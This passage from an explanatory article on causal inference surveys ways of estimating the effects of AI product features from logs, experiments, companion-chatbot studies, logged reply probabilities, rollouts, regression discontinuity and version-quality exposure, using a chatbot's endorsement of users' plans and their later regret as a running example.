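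The controls included how long each device was in use, time spent in each browser, past engagement, region, type of user (such as gamer or developer), manufacturer and technical specifications. People who chose the feature used their devices for about 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others.

On the general measure, devices with the feature scored 1.21 higher than devices without it in the observational sample, but only 0.43 higher in the experiment. Adjustment removed the excess. Young and Dillon adjusted the observational estimate using linear regression, separate outcome models for devices with and without the feature, matching, inverse-probability weighting and doubly robust estimation. All five 95% confidence intervals contained the experimental estimate.

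All five methods failed on the targeted outcome. Even the best estimated that the feature reduced the probability of the outcome by 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment, and adjustment had barely changed the raw difference. Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder, because among devices with the feature their controls predicted this outcome hardly better than guessing.

The feature's effect may also have differed between the two samples. Without the feature, 98.6% of devices had the targeted outcome. If volunteers' devices differed only in how they would have performed without the feature, their figure would have to be about 88%, which would make them very unusual. The feature may instead have had a larger effect on the devices of people who wanted it, some of whom could have been using it for months. The observational estimate could then be right for the volunteers but wrong for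 everyone else.

One of the controls, device use, is questionable too. Young and Dillon describe it in the text as measured before the two-week study period, but define it in their list of variables as use during that period. In the experiment, devices that received the feature at random were in use 8% longer than the others, a difference of about eight standard errors. Either the feature increased use, in which case controlling for use could hide part of its effect, or the assignment wasn't entirely random.

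### Modelling choices that changed the result

Success on the general measure depended on how carefully Young and Dillon fitted their models. To ensure overlap, they first discarded devices whose estimated probability of having the feature was below 2.6% or above 97.4%. This removed nearly a third of the observational sample. Without this step, only the interval from doubly robust estimation contained the experimental estimate.

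They also compared models by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. The best, a set of decision trees with tuned settings, explained about 13% of the variation in general performance. Linear regression explained about 10%, and a random forest with default settings about 6%. When they used that random forest for doubly robust estimation, some weights became so large that the estimated effect was −55, with a standard error of 84. Adjusting with the other poorly fitting models left about as much bias as not adjusting.

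This advice is useful because an evaluator can check such predictions without an experiment. But good predictions help only if the controls are the right ones, and a wrong control, such as a mediator, may predict the outcome extremely well.

Sensitivity analysis was less useful here. On the general measure, where the estimate was right, a hidden confounder could have removed the effect by explaining 1.3% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between its effects on the two). On the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong, it would have had to explain about 75%. The analysis tested only whether the true effect could be zero, and the effect on the targeted outcome was far too large to be zero. A company weighing a feature's benefits against its costs should instead calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to push the benefit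 below the cost.

The observational data did show which devices the feature affected most. In the experiment, the reduction in the targeted outcome ranged from 23 percentage points in the least affected group to 46 in the most affected. The observational estimates put the same groups in the same order but were higher, ranging from 41 to 56 points. An evaluator with similar data might correctly identify the users whom endorsement harms most but overstate the harm to every group.

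### Why some comparisons succeed

Two earlier studies of Facebook users also reached contrasting results. In 2019, Brett Gordon and colleagues compared observational estimates of the effects of advertising with the results of large randomised experiments on the same campaigns. Each experiment withheld the adverts from a random control group. Facebook's algorithm determined which of the other users saw them, so the researchers could also compare people who saw an advert with similar people who didn't. Even when the researchers controlled for many variables, these comparisons often gave the wrong effect, usually one that was too large.

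Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy studied whether people share a link because a friend shared it, and compared their observational estimates with the results of a large experiment. Controlling for demographic variables removed little of the bias, but controlling for people's past behaviour towards similar links removed most of it. When they controlled for thousands of measures of past behaviour, their estimate was close to the experimental one.

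The controls in the successful cases seem to have captured why some people received the treatment and others didn't. Someone's past sharing is a good predictor of both what their friends share and what they will share next. But Facebook's advertising algorithm targeted people it predicted were likely to respond, and the researchers' controls only partly reproduced those predictions. Like Amazon's recommender, the algorithm tended to reach people who were already interested. Adverts also have small effects, so the bias from even modest confounding can be larger than the effect. This suggests that, for the chatbot, a record of how each user acted on earlier plans would be a much better control than age or country.

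Overlap between the treated and comparison groups also matters. Robert LaLonde began this line of research in 1986 by testing whether observational methods could reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Young and Dillon reanalysed a later version of his data. When they used a comparison group from one national survey, their estimates of the effect on earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $2,400, and the experimental benchmark was $1,761. When they used a group from another survey, which contained few people like the trainees, three methods gave about $1,000 and matching gave roughly −$1,300, against a benchmark of $1,775.

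### How much can logs add if their bias is unknown?

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* that an evaluator who has a small experiment and a large number of logs may gain nothing by combining them. They build on a 2004 result by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Edward Kaplan.

Suppose the experiment estimates that endorsement raises regret by 4 points, with a standard error of 2, while 20 analyses of different logs give 9 points on average. The 9 points could be a true effect of 9 with no bias, an effect of 4 plus a bias of 5, or an effect of −1 plus a bias of 10. If the evaluator considers every size of bias equally plausible, she cannot use the logs to tell which is right. Her best estimate remains 4 points, with a standard error of 2, however many conversations the logs contain.

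Wu and colleagues then consider an evaluator who tries to learn about the biases from the studies themselves. If the biases average zero, adding more observational studies brings the combined estimate closer to the truth. But the evaluator rarely has reason to assume that they do, since users who seek endorsement may be prone to regret in every log. If the evaluator estimates the average bias from the same data, the combined estimate goes back to 4 points. The calculated standard error still shrinks as the number of logs grows, so the evaluator becomes more confident even though the extra logs don't improve the estimate.

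Their solution is to add calibration studies, which are observational comparisons where the true effect is known to be zero. These work like the negative controls used to test an adjustment, except that the evaluator uses many of them to estimate the distribution of the bias. If the calibration studies find an average effect of 3 points, the evaluator subtracts this from the 9 points to get 6. If that corrected figure has a standard error of 1 point, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

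(4/2² + 6/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 5.6 points.

This works only if the biases in the calibration studies and the main studies come from the same distribution. The negative control suggested earlier, regret about decisions made before the conversation, may not meet this condition.

Evaluators also usually know more than the argument assumes. For example, they might think that all 20 analyses share a bias that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Including the logs then moves the estimate from 4 points to about 4.7, which is a small change for millions of conversations.

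### Companion chatbots and well-being

Researchers have used several designs to study whether companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, affect well-being. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who mainly used it for companionship reported well-being 0.48 lower on a standardised scale, but more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

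The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether chatbot companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people seek it out. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, which suggests that at least some of the association comes from who chooses this use. The definition of the treatment also matters, because only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51% described their relationship with it in words such as "friend" or "partner".

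In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, and collected their posts for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. They matched users on activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of poor mental health.

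They then compared the *changes* in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. This method removes fixed differences between people, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

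Replika users' posts came to express more grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and also showed more attention to other people. The increase in grief shows why the assumption is weak. Yuan and colleagues note that grief is a common reason for adopting a companion chatbot. If someone's partner dies in March and they install Replika in April, their posts will express more grief afterwards whatever Replika does, and matching on their posts from the previous year can't fully account for this. A person's first forum post may also come months after they started using the chatbot.

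Randomised studies avoid these problems but have so far tested other treatments. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People who chose and got the AI rated their enjoyment 1.09 points higher than people who chose and got a human. An observational survey would find a similar gap, because most people in everyday life talk to whomever they choose, and researchers might conclude from it that everyone would enjoy talking to an AI more. But among people who had wanted a human, those assigned to the AI did not enjoy the conversation significantly more than those who got a human.

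Shi and colleagues also report on a 28-day trial of 981 participants, which Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it how they would have felt without a chatbot.

| Evidence | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome |
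|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Using Character.AI mainly for companionship | Using it mainly for something else | Self-reported well-being |
| Reddit posts (Yuan and colleagues) | First post in a Replika forum | Posting about other AI, or none | Emotional language |
| Five-minute experiments (Shi and colleagues) | Talking to an AI | Talking to a stranger | Ratings and next choice of partner |
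| 28-day trial | Assigned topic, with text or voice | Other topics, text or voice | Loneliness, dependence, preferences |

Both observational studies link companionship with signs of poorer well-being. The trial's null result doesn't contradict them, because no one in it was randomly assigned to have or not have a companion. Yuan and colleagues consider such random assignment neither practical nor ethical. A less intrusive alternative would be to recruit people who already want a companion chatbot and ask a random half to wait a month. That would measure the effect on the people most likely to use one, who may respond differently from people assigned one against their wishes.

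### When software assigns the treatment

Software chooses which reply an AI system gives each user, often partly at random, whereas a researcher studying a medical treatment usually has to guess why a doctor gave it to one patient and not another. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) treat each reply as a tiny experiment on one user. To use these experiments, the evaluator needs to know what else each user could have seen and how likely each possibility was.

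They distinguish three kinds of data, depending on whether the company:

- logged the probability of the reply it showed, along with an alternative;
- logged alternative replies but no probabilities;
- can run the same system again on the saved conversation.

#### Logged probabilities

Suppose the chatbot drafts an endorsing and a neutral reply for each of 2,000 users, then picks one at random. Half the users are distressed. They write in a way that makes the system choose the endorsement with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the others. As before, endorsement raises regret by 5 points and distress raises it by 20:

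| | Regret after endorsement | Regret after a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 280 of 800 | 60 of 200 |
| Not distressed | 30 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| All | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The raw gap is 17 points. The logs don't record distress, but they do record the probability of each reply. Inverse-probability weighting gives

P(regret | do(endorsement)) = (280/0.8 + 30/0.2) / 2,000 = 25%

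P(regret | do(neutral reply)) = (60/0.2 + 80/0.8) / 2,000 = 20%.

The evaluator recovers the 5-point effect without measuring distress or knowing it exists. Distress can affect the choice of reply only by changing the probability, so controlling for the probability blocks every backdoor path. The evaluator doesn't need to know the rest of the causal graph.

#### Logged alternatives

Now suppose the company logs no probabilities, but generates a second reply to each message in the same way and stores it without showing it. For a distressed user, the chance that the shown reply endorses the plan and the stored one doesn't is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.8, also 16%. The same holds for the other users. Among pairs that differ, it is therefore a coin flip which reply the user saw, and the evaluator can simply compare regret between the two groups:

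- 320 users saw the endorsement, and 80 of them (25%) regretted their decision;
- 320 users saw the neutral reply, and 64 of them (20%) regretted it.

The evaluator has to leave out the 1,360 users whose two replies were of the same kind. Of the 680 with two endorsing replies, 640 are distressed, so including them would bring the confounding back.

The weights must match how the alternative reply was generated. Athey and colleagues suggest recording the probabilities of both replies and dividing each by their sum. This is correct if the system first fixes two candidate replies and then chooses between them in proportion to those probabilities. Here the alternative is an independent second draw, so either reply was equally likely to be the one shown, and unequal weights would bias the estimate.

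#### Replaying the system

If the company stored neither probabilities nor alternatives, an evaluator may still be able to run the same model on the saved conversation. Estimating the probability by generating, say, ten replies and counting how many endorse the plan would bias the weights. They use one divided by the probability, and random errors in the estimate make that reciprocal too large on average.

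Athey and colleagues avoid the bias by letting the number of replays vary. If the user received an endorsement, the evaluator keeps generating replies until r of them endorse the plan. If this takes T replays, T/r is an unbiased estimate of the weight. With r = 5 and T = 20, for example, the conversation gets a weight of 4. Rare replies take many replays to reproduce, so the evaluator should exclude conversations in which one kind of reply almost never occurs.

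The replays must use the same model version, hidden instructions and settings as the original conversation. The evaluator can check this by comparing how often the replays and the original replies endorse the plan. For example, among conversations in which 30% of replays endorse it, about 30% of the original replies should also endorse it.

#### What this does not solve

These methods remove confounding of the reply, but they estimate the natural effect of endorsement, which includes the effects of features that vary with it, rather than its isolated effect. To separate the effect of endorsement from that of the lists of next steps, the evaluator would need pairs of replies that differ in endorsement but not in lists. Even then, the paired replies could differ in features that the evaluator didn't record.

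The randomness must also come from the system itself. If users can ask for another reply until they like one, the last reply reflects their choice, so the evaluator should analyse the first. An outside auditor would also need the users' outcomes and either the company's logs or, at least, its exact model and the saved conversations.

### Rollouts, holdouts and thresholds

Companies also create useful comparisons through staged rollouts, in which some users get a new version before others. If the company chooses the early users at random, the rollout is an ordinary experiment until the rest receive the new version. An evaluator measuring regret after 30 days therefore needs at least 30 days between stages. If the company starts with volunteers or with one country, the evaluator has to use difference-in-differences and assume that regret would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both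 groups.

In a holdout, a random group of users keeps the old version for longer. Chou and colleagues recommend this for measuring long-term, cumulative effects. The group can be fairly small. With 10,000 users on the old version, a million on the new one, and regret rates near 18%, the standard error of the difference in regret rates is about 0.4 points, small enough to detect the 1.5-point difference in our example. But *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) says long holdouts are rare because companies must maintain two versions and withhold improvements from some users.

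Both designs estimate the effect of the whole version, but a randomly assigned version can also serve as the anchor variable for endorsement.

A regression discontinuity design can use a fixed threshold to estimate an effect even when nothing is random. Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the chatbot replies neutrally whenever the score is 0.7 or higher. Users whose messages score 0.69 and 0.71 should be very similar, but only the first can receive an endorsement. If the chatbot endorses every plan below the threshold, and regret is 24% just below it and 19% just above it, endorsement raises regret by about 5 percentage points for these users. Ordinary adjustment for the score would fail for lack of overlap, because no score receives both kinds of reply. The design instead assumes that everything else that affects regret changes smoothly around 0.7. That would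 be false if users learned to reword their messages to get under the threshold, or if the same score also triggered a warning. The estimate is also weak evidence about users whose scores are far from the threshold, such as 0.2.

Tribbia explains that a release date usually makes a poor threshold because companies often launch a new model alongside an advertising campaign and press coverage.

### When everyone gets the new version at once

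Tribbia proposes a method for this situation that relies on new models rarely improving equally at everything. If a model gets much better at coding but only slightly better at creative writing, programmers experience a larger improvement than novelists who use the same version.

The method calculates the quality each user experiences as

Q = Σ_c (share of the user's activity in task c) × (quality of the current version at task c).

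Suppose the current version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time coding and 20% writing experiences a quality of 4.28, and someone with the opposite mix experiences 3.90. The method then compares people on the same version to see whether those with higher experienced quality use the product more. This removes the effect of anything that influences all of that version's users equally, such as a general advertising campaign. The task shares come from the first seven weeks and stay fixed, because users may later move towards tasks at which the model has improved.

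Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with a known effect of quality on the number of days people used the product. The method recovered 81 to 88% of this effect, depending on the statistical model. A regression without version controls recovered 63%, and using current instead of fixed shares gave 62%.

The method underestimated the effect partly because seven weeks of activity give an imprecise measure of a person's usual mix of tasks. Dividing the estimate by the reliability of the task shares, 0.861, brought it to 102% of the true effect. But the same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes worse. For session length, where the true value was 0.4, it changed the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459. With real data, an evaluator wouldn't know the true value and could easily apply the correction where it makes the estimate worse.

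The method requires several assumptions:

- among users of the same version with similar baseline characteristics, the mix of tasks is unrelated to engagement except through quality;
- the quality scores reflect what users experience;
- users' earlier mix of tasks still roughly describes what they do;
- quality differs between tasks.

The synthetic data was built to satisfy the main assumption, so the results can't show whether it holds for real users. Programmers and novelists differ in many ways besides their exposure to model quality. If a competitor releases a better coding tool in the same month, programmers may leave just as the model improves for them. Controlling for model version won't remove this bias, because the competitor's release affects only some users. Tribbia also tested whether the next version's quality predicted current engagement, which should reveal this kind of confounding.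 It did predict engagement, but its correlation with current quality was 0.97 in the synthetic data, so the test couldn't distinguish confounding from the effect of current quality.

An evaluator could adapt the design to endorsement. Suppose a new version's endorsement rate rises by 30 percentage points for plans to leave a job but by only 5 for plans to lend money. If endorsement causes regret, regret should rise more among people who had usually asked about jobs than among those who had usually asked about lending. But a worsening job market would produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would still need to know what else had changed for those users.
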